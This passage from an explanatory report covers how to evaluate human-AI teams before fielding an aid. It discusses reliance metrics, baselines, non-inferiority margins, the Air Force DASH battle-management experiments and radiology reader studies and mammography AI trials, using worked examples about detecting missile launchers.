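To check whether operators catch errors, testers can plant some in the trial, preferably copies of mistakes the model made in development. They record whether the operator noticed each error, how long that took, and whether the operator corrected it before it caused harm. Noticing and recovering need separate measures because an analyst may see at once that the aid has stopped flagging anything under cloud, but then need an hour to search the backlog by hand. The National Academies committee mentions *out-of-the-loop recovery time*, which is how long a person who has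 been leaving work to automation takes to resume control. Researchers have long distinguished performance after automation fails from routine performance. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, treats them as separate outcomes.

Planted errors can make a crew look more vigilant than it is. People who have seen five mistakes in a morning will look for a sixth, whereas in service they might not see one for weeks. Testers can reduce this effect by spreading a few errors over several days, though this makes the trial longer.

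Error recovery is normally a diagnostic measure without its own pass mark, because errors the crew misses already lower the outcome score. But recovery from rare, dangerous errors should have its own pass mark. If the AI makes such an error once in a thousand images, the average result will hardly change whether or not the crew catches it.

### Reliance when the AI is right and when it is wrong

The rates *u* and *c* from the team accuracy formula separate cases where the AI is right from cases where it is wrong, but they don't show whether the AI changed the analyst's judgment. When the analyst and the AI both classify an image correctly, the analyst may not have relied on the AI.

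Most researchers deal with this by having people decide, see the AI's answer and decide again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed used a procedure of this kind. It yields two rates, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) expresses as formulas:

- *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which people switched to the AI's right answer, out of those where they were wrong at first and the AI was right.
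- *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases in which people kept their own right answer, out of those where they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

Simpler measures can fail to distinguish good reliance from bad. Suppose two units each judge whether 200 images contain a launcher. The AI is right on 160. At first, each unit is right on 145 and disagrees with the AI on 65. The AI is right on 40 of those 65, and the analysts are right on the other 25.

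| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's right answer | 40 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Kept their own right answer | 20 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Share of disagreements in which they switched | 69% | 69% |
| Final answers that agree with the AI | 90% | 90% |
| Final accuracy | 90% | 70% |

Both units switch equally often and agree with the AI equally often. Unit A does better than the AI's 80 percent and its own initial 72.5 percent, and unit B does worse than both. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some researchers don't measure reliance and only compare joint accuracy with that of people alone. That comparison would show that unit B does worse with the AI than without it, but not that its analysts abandon their own right answers.

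The drawback of the two-step procedure is that few analysts in service write down an answer before they look at the aid's. Answering first probably makes people think harder, so two-step results may overstate how well analysts perform with an aid that shows its flags immediately. A test agency could use the procedure on a small set of images to diagnose reliance, and run the rest of the trial the way the unit will work in service.

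### Trust and satisfaction

Operators' ratings of how much they trust an aid are a poor guide to what they do with it, although collecting ratings is much easier than logging behavior. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the research and found that the average correlation across people between trust in automation and dependence on it was quite low. When experimenters made the automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as use did. A program office that relied on the ratings would overestimate how much an improved model had changed its crews' behavior.

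Similarly, Ranes and colleagues found that aviators' general tendency to trust technology predicted how much they reported trusting this automation, but neither questionnaire predicted how much they used it. Use also did not differ detectably between 70 percent and 90 percent reliable automation. With 17 people and five-minute trials, the study could have missed modest effects, but its result is consistent with the wider review.

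People also misjudge whether a tool has helped them, so a satisfaction survey can support buying a tool that slows them down. AI Frontiers cites a 2025 study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, in which software developers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed they had finished 20 percent faster.

Questionnaires are still useful as diagnostics. If a crew has stopped using an aid, its members can often explain why, and the reason won't appear in a log of their clicks. But a high rating should never make up for a poor result, particularly since people may like an aid because it agrees with them.

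### Joint Activity Testing

All of these measures can look fine on average while the team fails badly on the hardest cases. Joint Activity Testing, a method from Ohio State University, tracks how a team's performance changes as its task gets harder. In *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, Morey and Rayo say the method should help testers anticipate how a team will respond to untested situations.

Testers choose a measure of performance and a measure of challenge, then give teams cases that range from easy to very hard. They plot performance against challenge and look for the point where performance collapses. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* calls a sudden collapse *brittleness*. It also recommends plotting efficiency against accuracy, since a team may stay accurate on hard cases only by slowing down.

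In this invented example, the challenge is how much of each launcher the netting covers, and each figure is the share of launchers that teams find.

| Share of launcher under netting | Team with aid X | Team with aid Y |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 86% |
| A quarter | 92% | 83% |
| Half | 88% | 78% |
| Three-quarters | 45% | 73% |
| Average | 80% | 80% |

Aid X is better against a careless enemy and much worse against one who uses plenty of netting. An enemy who learned of this weakness would have a strong reason to use more netting.

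The largest published example comes from hospitals. In a study that Morey, Rayo and Woods describe in AI Frontiers, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated how worried they were about the patient. In some cases they also saw an AI's estimate of the risk of an emergency. Compared with working without AI, they were 53 to 67 percent better at distinguishing emergencies from other cases when the predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 percent worse when the predictions were most misleading. A loss of more than 100 percent means that they worried more about patients who had no emergency than about those who did.

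The two ranges describe the extremes, not the usual effect, and nearly all the participants were students. Still, the algorithm did poorly on some of these cases that the nurses handled easily without AI, and its bad predictions wiped out the nurses' advantage. A chart with a single scale of difficulty does not represent this well. For the launcher aid, testers would need to vary both how hard the images are for people and how well the AI does on them, which multiplies the number of cases.

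The developers acknowledge that the method takes considerable expertise. Their hope of predicting results beyond the tested range also calls for caution, because a curve that falls gently up to three-quarters netting could drop sharply just past it. The method is most convincing when testers raise the difficulty until the team fails.

### Combining the measures

A program office that measures several outcomes needs a rule for turning the results into one decision. It can combine them in a weighted score, which lets a strong result on one measure make up for a weak result on another. Or it can set a separate minimum for each measure and reject the aid if it misses any of them.

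Suppose a trial includes 1,000 launchers and 10,000 civilian trucks of similar size. For the weighted score, where lower is better, officials assign one point to each missed launcher, ten to each civilian truck that analysts report as a launcher, and ten to each minute of the median time.

| | Analysts alone | Analysts with the aid | Minimum standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time to a correct report | 6 minutes | 4 minutes | 5 minutes or less |
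| Launchers missed | 200 | 150 | 180 or fewer |
| Civilian trucks reported | 10 | 14 | 12 or fewer |
| Weighted score | 360 | 330 | none |

With the aid, analysts work faster and find 50 more launchers, but they also report four more civilian trucks. The aid raises the score from 330 to 360, so it passes if the rule is to beat the unaided score. If each measure has its own minimum, it fails because of the trucks.

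The disagreement comes from the weight of ten, which counts one wrongly reported truck as equal to ten missed launchers. At any weight above 17.5, the aid would do worse on the weighted score as well. Officials may have good reasons for choosing ten, but they should have to defend that weight openly, because the total of 330 doesn't show it.

The weighted score also depends on the mix of cases. With 100 launchers instead of 1,000 and the same error rates, analysts alone would score 180 and analysts with the aid 195, so the aid would fail. Minimums written as rates don't have this problem, but they can hide the effect of speed. If analysts used the time the aid saved to examine 50% more images, they would report 21 civilian trucks in the time that unaided analysts report 10.

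Separate minimums are also rigid. A team that reported 13 trucks would fail even if it found every launcher. Each added minimum makes a good aid more likely to fail by chance. An aid with a 95 percent chance of meeting each of six independent minimums has only a 74 percent chance of meeting all six.

A sensible compromise is to set minimums only for results that should not be traded away, such as reports of civilian vehicles and recovery from the AI's most dangerous errors. Officials can then use a weighted score to compare the aids that meet those minimums. In their simulated minefield, Singh and Szajnfarber likewise measured performance by crossing time and risk by the number of mines hit, and they kept the two separate, which kept a fast crossing from offsetting an explosion.

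## Which comparison counts as a pass

The launcher team scored 85 percent, five points higher than the analysts alone and three points lower than the AI alone. Officials need to choose the baseline before the trial, because anyone who wants a particular verdict can look for a baseline that gives it after seeing the results.

### Five baselines

| Baseline | Question it answers | When it is the right one |
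|---|---|---|
| Unaided operators | Does the aid help? | Units now do the task by hand |
| Tools now in use | Is it worth switching? | The aid would replace another |
| AI alone | Do the operators improve the result? | The force could really run the AI without them |
| Better of human and AI | Does the team beat both its members? | Either could do the job alone |
| Fixed mission standard | Is the result good enough? | The mission fails below a known level |

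Unaided operators are the natural baseline for a unit that still searches images by eye, but comparing against them overstates the benefit of a new aid if the unit already has another. Suppose analysts find 80 percent of launchers by eye, 84 percent with their present software and 85 percent with the new aid. The new aid then improves their present performance by one point instead of five, and a commander may not think that worth retraining a whole shift. The Air Force's battle laboratory in Nevada uses its current capability as the baseline. Its commander, Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, says in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* that a new capability "has got to be measured against something" before anyone can know that it is beneficial.

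The AI-alone result is easy to obtain but harder to interpret. If policy requires an analyst to confirm every launcher, the force can't adopt the AI by itself, and a team that performs worse than the AI alone may still be the best option available. The loss from requiring the human check is then three launchers in every hundred.

Requiring the team to beat the better of the human alone and the AI alone is a test for synergy. In the launcher example the AI is clearly better, so the baseline is the AI alone. When the two are close, testers may not know which is really better. If they wait for the trial and use the higher score, they will tend to pick whichever was lucky, which makes the baseline too high. It is safer to require the team to beat each of them separately.

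A fixed standard makes sense when a commander can act on a failure. If a port is safe only when analysts find 90 percent of the launchers within range, a team that finds 85 percent has failed, even if it has improved, and the commander can move the ships. If the commander has no alternative to searching, rejecting the aid only returns the unit to the 80 percent it finds without it. Testers could also reach a fixed percentage by choosing easier images. The other baselines are less vulnerable to this because everyone sees the same images.

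### Superiority, non-inferiority and equivalence

A trial only estimates the difference between the team and its baseline. Other analysts or other images would have produced a somewhat different figure. Testers express this uncertainty as a 95 percent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true difference in about 95 trials out of 100.

Let *L* and *U* be the lower and upper ends of that interval for the team's score minus the baseline's, and let *m* be a margin that officials fix in advance. There are three common tests:

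- Superiority: the team is better than the baseline. It passes if *L* > 0.
- Non-inferiority: the team is not worse by more than the margin. It passes if *L* > −*m*.
- Equivalence: the team is neither worse nor better by more than the margin. It passes if *L* > −*m* and *U* < *m*.

The table applies them to the launcher team, with a margin of five points against the AI alone. The larger of two imagined trials estimates each difference to within 1.5 points, and the smaller only to within six.

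| Comparison | Average difference | Large trial | Small trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team against unaided analysts | +5 | +3.5 to +6.5: superior | −1 to +11: not shown |
| Team against AI alone | −3 | −4.5 to −1.5: not superior, but non-inferior | −9 to +3: neither shown |

In the large trial, the team is definitely worse than the AI but also non-inferior to it, because "non-inferior" means "not worse by more than we agreed to accept". The result would also pass an equivalence test, since the whole interval lies between −5 and +5.

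The averages are identical in the small trial, but the aid passes none of the comparisons, even though a shortfall of three points is inside the margin of five. If the team's true shortfall were exactly five points, it would pass by luck about half the time when judged by the average, but only about one time in 40 when judged by the lower bound. Using the lower bound also gives a program office a reason to pay for a better trial, whereas using the average would reward it for running a small, noisy one.

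The small trial's result could also be misread. Its interval includes zero, so the tester could truthfully report "no significant difference" between the team and the AI. A hurried reader would take this to mean that they perform equally well, even though the team might be nine points worse. To claim that two things perform equally well, testers need to set a margin, the largest difference they would treat as negligible, and show that the whole interval fits inside it.

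Superiority is the right test when the aid's only purpose is to improve the result. Non-inferiority suits an aid that has some other benefit. If analysts with the aid work twice as fast, for example, a commander may only need to know that they don't miss many more launchers than before. Equivalence is seldom the right test for acceptance, because nobody objects to a team that does better than expected. It is more useful for checking whether two training courses lead to the same performance, so that a result from one also covers the other.

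### Choosing the margin

A five-point margin is hard to defend, partly because the launcher AI finds eight points more than unaided analysts. A team allowed to fall eight points short of the AI could be no better than the analysts were without it. Drug regulators face the same problem when a company compares a new medicine with an established one, and they want a margin small enough to preserve a good part of the established drug's benefit. To keep at least half of the AI's eight points, officials would set the margin at four. The large trial, with its lower bound of −4.5, would then fail.

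So a single point decides the result, and officials must therefore set the margin before they see any data. They should also express the margin as missed launchers. The AI finds 88 percent of launchers, so a five-point margin would allow misses to rise from 12 to 17 in every hundred. With an AI that found 98 percent, the same margin would allow misses to rise from two to seven, so a margin that was tolerable for one model may be far too generous for a more accurate successor.

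If each new tool may be two points worse than the one it replaces, five successive replacements could lose ten points without any of them failing the test. Holding every tool to the same minimum prevents this.

For most AI aids, a defensible rule would require the team to outperform current practice, whether that is unaided work or an older tool, and to meet any minimum the mission requires. A non-inferiority test against the AI alone then limits how much performance the force gives up to keep people in the decision. Synergy, where the team outperforms both the people alone and the AI alone, is too demanding as a general requirement because it would reject the launcher aid and return the analysts to finding 80 percent of launchers.

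### The DASH experiments

The Air Force has compared people and AI on the same military tasks in a series of experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In each two-week event in Las Vegas, companies and a military software team build tools for a step in battle management, the work of directing aircraft and other forces during a fight. The published results, mostly from press releases and interviews, include much more detail about the software than about the people using it.

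| Event | People alone | Software alone | People with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | No absolute figures | More than twice as many problems answered as people alone | Decision time cut sevenfold |
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | About 16 minutes, 3 options | About 8 seconds, 10 options, some not viable | No public figure |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | About 19 minutes, 48% viable | Under a minute, 97% viable (best tool) | No public figure |
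| MASH, May 2026 | 50 to 60 minutes per task | No public figure | Five or six tasks in the time of one, by one officer's account |
| DASH, July 2026 | No public figure | No public figure | No public figure |

DASH 1 was designed to make the right comparison. Henley (2025) reports in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that crews first worked through a scenario with their existing tools and training, then faced similar scenarios with the new software. Because every crew worked without the software first, some of the improvement may be due to practice, although practice could hardly explain a sevenfold gain in speed. Having half the crews start with the software would have removed this doubt.

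Speed is the only joint result reported with a number. The software alone answered more than twice as many problems as the unaided crews and produced three times as many valid solutions. Breaking Defense reported the first figure as the number of problems that people could address with the aids, which presents a standalone result as a joint one. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the team behind the experiment, said that machine errors were "on par with human error". He was claiming equivalence, but without a margin or an interval, nobody can tell how large a difference the claim allows.

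Accounts differ on DASH 2, in which the task was to match weapons to targets. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team, gave the times and counts in the table to The War Zone for *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He said the machine's options "weren't necessarily completely viable", citing an infrared-guided weapon proposed for a cloudy day. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the machines produced 30 times as many options as human-only teams, with accuracy on par with people's. It also says that one change to an algorithm would have raised the validity of its recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90. That may be right, but developers can find such a change once they know which answers were wrong, so only a test on new problems would show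 whether it works.

According to the same release, the final demonstrations compared the speed, quantity and quality of people's work with and without the software. So the Air Force apparently has the joint result for DASH 2, but it has published the machines' results instead.

### What 97 percent against 48 percent means

DASH 3 produced the most striking figures, which were for drawing up courses of action. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team, spoke openly about the figures' limits in an interview with Breaking Defense.

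The 97 percent score came from the best of seven teams' tools, and picking the best after the fact exaggerates how good it is. Suppose all seven tools really produced valid plans 90 percent of the time, and judges scored 30 plans from each. About three times in four, at least one tool would get 29 or more right, which is a score of at least 97 percent. A fairer test would choose the winner and then give it fresh problems. Still, this kind of luck accounts for only a few points of the 49-point gap.

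The choice of problems probably matters more. The organizers deliberately took people beyond their normal training, with scenarios that mixed air, space, sea and electronic warfare. One participant, an enlisted airman, had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Crews also worked without their usual classified networks and real performance data. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, which people under time pressure forgot or misremembered. Ohlund pointed out that the computer does not forget. The stress was realistic, and a force that expects to fight in unfamiliar conditions should want to know about it. But 48 percent is a poor estimate of what a trained staff achieves on its ordinary work, which is the baseline a program office would need.

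The tool and the crews also started from different material. The company behind the winning tool had standardized all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. Someone would have to do this preparation in a real operation too, so the under-a-minute figure excludes part of the job.

Weather had caused trouble in DASH 2. The U.S. Air Force says the DASH 3 simulation could not fully include weather effects such as airfield closures, so operators announced them instead. It is therefore unclear whether the tools had overcome the weakness General Claude described. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps in making an executable plan.

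Even if both percentages are exactly right, almost any crew using that tool would pass if compared with unaided people and fail if compared with the tool alone. The crew would do worse than unaided people only if it rejected or ruined more than half of the tool's good plans. To beat the tool alone, it could ruin no more than about three good plans in a hundred, even if it repaired every bad one.

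The evidence of what crews did with the plans is still anecdotal. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a participant, told the Air Force that some outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. A viable plan can still be incomplete, so this doesn't conflict with the 97 percent figure. It suggests that people were adding something that a viability score doesn't measure.

### The 2026 events

In May 2026, the Air Force linked tools for three steps in an event it called MASH. Linking the tools makes the test harder and more useful, because errors accumulate along a chain. If each of three tools were right 90 percent of the time, and their errors were independent, the chain would be right 73 percent of the time.

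The evidence on joint human-machine performance is one captain's recollection. Henley's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint* quotes Capt. Adam Sochia, who said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier and could now finish five or six. Sochia had also had a week's practice. The event's research lead described a "remarkable increase" in the volume and quality of plans during the second week, but gave no figures. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, Ohlund said in July that analysis was continuing and early trends showed much faster decisions.

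Another DASH took place that month. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes software that assessed both baseline runs and runs with the companies' tools in real time, so that crews and developers could immediately see each tool's effect. This is very close to the comparison an acceptance decision requires, but the release includes no numbers from it.

None of these events was an acceptance trial. They were meant to develop software and may have done that well, but the published figures are not enough to justify fielding a planning tool.

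### "Let the AI do it"

If the best tool produces twice as many viable plans as the staff, someone will ask why the staff should work on them at all. Military Times' *Let the AI do it* (2026) reports that Frank Kendall, Secretary of the Air Force from 2021 to 2025, told a roundtable in July 2026 that once AI is better than a person at deciding whom to kill, the force should let it decide, provided that "you got to be confident of that". He said that AI doesn't get tired or frightened, and that people make mistakes.

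Kendall's condition is stricter than the slogan, because he wants the machine to start out better than people at their best. For the launcher AI, this would mean a superiority test against rested, expert analysts. If the best of them find 90 percent of launchers, an AI that finds 88 percent does not qualify, even though it easily beats the average analyst. Kendall also wants simulations that record operators' interventions and check whether each was necessary, which would give testers most of what they need to calculate *u* and *c*.

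His own example falls short of that standard. He flew in an AI-controlled F-16 and concluded that it was already as good as the best pilots at that kind of maneuvering. Soon after the flight, Defense One (2024) reported his account of a roughly even contest with a very good pilot who had 2,000 or 3,000 hours of experience. One even contest is consistent with the AI being somewhat better or somewhat worse than that pilot.

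The objection still has merit. Human-machine teams have tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the human, so keeping people in the decision needs a reason.

One reason is that the law of war requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions to spare civilians and to judge whether the expected harm to them would be excessive. Testers can measure whether an AI is better at telling a launcher from a truck, because they know the right answer. But there is no agreed reference standard for judging excessive harm, so it is hard to see what trial could give Kendall the confidence he asks for.

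The Pentagon's directive on human judgment over the use of force does not require a person to approve every target. Ships' defensive guns can already fire on incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would react too slowly. Finney told SIGNAL Media that the human will always be the final decision-maker, but that decision may mean little if the person cannot check the target first. Critics at a Washington hearing feared that targeting would outpace people's ability to check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

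Another reply is that the AI's advantage holds only under the test's conditions. Suppose a new kind of netting cuts the AI's hit rate from 88 to 40 percent, while analysts using the AI notice the problem and their hit rate falls only from 85 to 70 percent. The analysts using the AI then do better overall than the AI alone if more than one launcher in 11 is under the new netting. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* similarly concludes from the war that analysts must know when to question the machine's recommendations.

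But unfamiliar conditions don't always favor people. In DASH 3 they seem to have favored the software, because everything it needed was in the briefing documents and the crews could not keep it all in mind. In DASH 2 the software failed to account for cloud, which any battle manager would have thought of. People are the better safeguard when the relevant fact is missing from the AI's data, but they may well be the weaker one when it is deep in a long document. Testers can find out which problem a unit is likely to face by including both kinds of case in their tests.

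The most promising reply is that Kendall assumes that either the person or the AI must do the whole task. Suppose four in five launchers are in open desert and the rest are among trees.

| | Open desert (80%) | Among trees (20%) | All launchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 95% | 60% | 88% |
| Analysts alone | 82% | 72% | 80% |
| AI takes the desert, analysts take the trees | 95% | 72% | 90.4% |

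The divided arrangement performs better than either the analysts or the AI alone, and no analyst has to correct the AI. The analysts also have only a fifth as many images to search, so they may do better than 72 percent. The arrangement depends on sorting the images reliably by terrain and on an AI whose weak spots are stable enough to plan around.

The Air Force is already mapping work in roughly this way. Its model of command and control breaks the process into more than 50 decision points and marks where automation could fit. Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that the model should help leaders see where to limit the machine for moral and ethical reasons. A division of work that looks good on such a map still needs a trial against both present practice and the AI alone, because analysts may find the work left to them harder or duller than anyone expected.

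## Reader studies in radiology as a model

The Air Force has released almost no figures comparing crews' performance with and without its planning tools. Radiologists have a standard way to make that comparison, the *reader study*, or multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) study, in which several people each judge many cases with and without an aid. American regulators have set out how to run one, and studies of routine screening show how far the results hold outside the laboratory.

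### The design, step by step

Testers first choose the cases and the readers who will judge the images. Readers should resemble the people who will use the aid, so a study of the launcher aid would need ordinary analysts from several units. The US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical software, gives detailed instructions in its guidance *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022). It warns that a few readers from one clinic may not represent everyone who will use a product.

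Few people screened have cancer, so testers usually *enrich* the test set with images that show it. They may also add images that people find hard to read. The FDA advises against adding images based on how the software performs on them, because that would bias the result.

Next, testers choose the reference standard. In medicine this may be a biopsy, a later scan or the opinion of a panel of doctors who should not be readers in the study. Testers also decide beforehand how closely a reader's mark must match a tumor's position to count as a hit. Readers then practice using the aid on images that will not appear in the test.

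In the basic design, every reader judges every case twice, once with the aid and once without. Because the same people and images appear on both sides of the comparison, an unusually skilled reader or an easy image favors neither. FDA recommends leaving at least four weeks between sessions so that readers forget the images. In a *cross-over* design, testers also split the images at random into two groups:

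| | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Image group A | Without the aid | With the aid |
| Image group B | With the aid | Without the aid |

If readers are sharper in the second session, both conditions benefit equally and the effect cancels out.

When software is only meant to give a second opinion, readers can judge an image alone and see the software's answer immediately afterwards, which takes one session instead of two. But they also get extra time with each image, and they may put less effort into the first answer because they know help is coming. As a remedy, FDA suggests withholding the aid on a random share of cases and telling readers which ones only after they have given their first answer.

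### The area under the ROC curve

For each image, a reader typically decides whether to report it and rates how likely it is to contain a target, for example from 0 to 100. The ratings help testers tell whether a reader recognizes launchers better or has only become more willing to report them.

Here are one analyst's invented ratings for eight images:

| | Four images with a launcher | Four images without |
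|---|---|---|
| Without the aid | 90, 70, 60, 30 | 80, 50, 20, 10 |
| With the aid | 95, 85, 60, 40 | 70, 50, 20, 10 |

If the analyst, working without the aid, reports everything rated above 55, the hit rate is three in four and the false alarm rate is one in four. Lowering the cutoff to 25 raises the hit rate to four in four and the false alarm rate to two in four. The *receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve* plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible cutoff.

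The area under this curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen image with a launcher gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen image without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The eight images form 16 such pairs. The analyst ranks 12 of them correctly without the aid and 13 with it, so the area rises from 0.75 to 0.81.

In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms (breast X-rays), 31 of them from women whose cancer appeared only after a negative screening. With software, the hit rate rose from 32.2 to 42.1 percent, but the false alarm rate also rose, from 16.9 to 23.9 percent. If the ratings behind these decisions followed two bell curves of equal width, a common assumption, the rates with and without software both correspond to an area under the ROC curve of about 0.64. The software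 may have made the radiologists more willing to call women back without making them any better at recognizing cancer.

The area can improve without changing any decision. In the invented ratings, the aid increases the area, but with a cutoff of 55 the analyst gets three hits and one false alarm both with and without it. FDA therefore recommends also reporting hit and false alarm rates, calculated from readers' actual decisions instead of their ratings.

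The full area under the curve includes cutoffs that no unit would use. If one image in 100 contains a launcher, a false alarm rate of 30 percent would produce about 30 false reports for every launcher, so testers may measure only the area under the part of the curve with few false alarms. Other variants count a hit only if the reader marks the right place. Otherwise, an analyst who missed the launcher but flagged the image because of a harmless truck in one corner would be credited with a hit.

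### The American rule for medical software

A US federal regulation, 21 CFR 892.2070, covers "medical image analyzers", which mark suspicious areas on mammograms, breast ultrasound images and chest and dental X-rays. It requires manufacturers to submit test results that "demonstrate that the device improves reader performance" among the intended users and patients.

This is the kind of joint performance criterion that the Pentagon's manual lacks. It requires augmentation but not synergy, and it sets no minimum improvement. The launcher aid would satisfy a similar rule if the improvement it produced over unaided analysts were statistically significant.

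The regulation allows standalone tests, side-by-side comparisons or a reader study, "as applicable", so it does not strictly require a reader study. The 2022 guidance is not binding. The American College of Radiology notes that FDA commonly recommends reader studies but that manufacturers might be able to use alternatives.

Under the guidance, the control is usually a reader without the software. For software meant as a second reader, the control can instead be two doctors reading the same images. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* used this harder baseline in a 2008 trial that enrolled 31,057 women and tested whether one reader with software could match two readers.

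FDA's advice on reusing test images would suit military programs well, because their images are scarce and often secret. Developers who learn which test images their software got wrong can tune it to those images, even unintentionally. FDA discourages reuse once developers have retrained the software. For manufacturers who reuse images anyway, it recommends drawing them at random from a growing collection, limiting how often each one appears, recruiting new readers, logging every access and showing developers only summary results.

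The company Harrison.ai petitioned FDA to exempt four kinds of radiology software, including medical image analyzers, from review before sale if they met certain conditions. FDA refused, as Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *This Week at FDA*. According to Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency's decision of April 1, 2026 cited its experience with one type of detection software. Over several years, FDA had put every application for that type on hold, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the applicants already had similar software on the market, so experience with one product evidently did not guarantee that a company would test the next one properly.

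The petition also argued that radiologists readily notice when a change makes the software worse. FDA replied that doctors often learn an answer was wrong only after it has led to a misdiagnosis. On a screening mammogram, they cannot be certain whether a flag is correct without a biopsy. A military analyst looking at a shape under camouflage netting has the same difficulty.

The regulation's wording has not changed since January 2020. In August 2026, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper requesting comments on how to evaluate medical devices that use generative AI, but the paper did not change any rules.

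### Mammography software in routine use

The FDA approved the first detection software for mammograms in 1998. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) describes how such software spread. In 2001, American radiologists used it on fewer than 5 percent of screening mammograms. Medicare, the public insurance program for older people, raised its payment for the software in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on 74 percent of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. The software cost more than $400 million a year.

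Lehman and colleagues compared 495,818 screenings that radiologists read with the software to 129,807 that they read without it, all from 2003 to 2009. The reference standard was whether cancer registries recorded a diagnosis within a year of the screening.

| | With software | Without software |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 91.6% | 91.4% |
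| Cancers found per 1,000 screenings | 4.1 | 4.1 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The 107 radiologists who had worked both with and without the software found 83.3 percent of cancers with it and 89.6 percent without it. That result is less certain, because it comes from a subgroup and nobody assigned the software at random. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the results, so inexperience does not explain the lack of benefit.

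An earlier analysis of 1.6 million mammograms from 1998 to 2006, summarized by NEJM Clinician, found that at centers that adopted the software, the share of women called back rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent, while the share of cancers found did not change.

The number of false marks helps explain this. Lehman and colleagues' most optimistic estimate is that, for every 1,000 women, the software could reveal one additional cancer but would also make 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. A radiologist who dismisses thousands of marks will easily dismiss the useful one too. Radiologists may also have been less careful where the software marked nothing. Lehman and colleagues cite a reader study in which radiologists were less likely to act on certain visible abnormalities if the software had not marked them.

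Standalone testing is partly to blame for this history, which is often read as a warning about laboratory studies in general. According to Lehman and colleagues, the early supporting studies measured how many cancers the software marked on selected mammograms, not how many more cancers radiologists found with its help. They also cite a large later reader study that found no effect on radiologists' interpretations, which matches the results from routine practice. A good reader study before 1998 might have shown the same thing many years earlier, before several billion dollars had been spent.

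Reader studies and field trials can disagree. Gallas (2022), in *Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis*, describes VIPER, a reader study that used images from a field trial of 42,760 women. The trial had compared digital with film mammography, and among women with dense breasts it found an area under the curve of 0.78 for digital images and 0.68 for film. VIPER's readers, using images from 716 of the women, showed no detectable difference between the two. Laboratory conditions may have hidden a real advantage, or the trial's result may have been due to chance, since researchers tend to follow up the subgroup with the most striking result.

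### Randomized screening trials of AI

Newer AI has done better in a trial on real patients. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* describes the Swedish MASAI trial, in which researchers randomly assigned 105,915 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. According to Lund University, the AI marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it.

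The main outcome was *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between a negative screening and the next one. The final results appeared in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026). According to epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026), there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI (about 82 cases) and 1.76 without it (about 93). The ratio was 0.88, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, which met the trial's non-inferiority margin.

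ecancer reported that AI "reduces" later diagnoses by 12 percent, but the interval is compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more. The trial ruled out a large increase and did not establish a decrease. The evidence that AI helped find cancers at screening is stronger. Radiologists supported by AI found 80.5 percent of the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent under standard reading, and this difference was statistically significant. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, adds that they found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, with 44 percent less reading work and no significant rise in false alarms.

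A reader study of the AI's marks could not have established all of this. The Swedish trial changed both how many radiologists read each image and what they saw on the screen, and its result measures the combined effect. The radiologists also knew that real patients depended on their decisions. But the trial does not show how much of the improvement came from the marks and how much from sending the riskiest images to two readers. A reader study could help answer that, so the two methods work best together.

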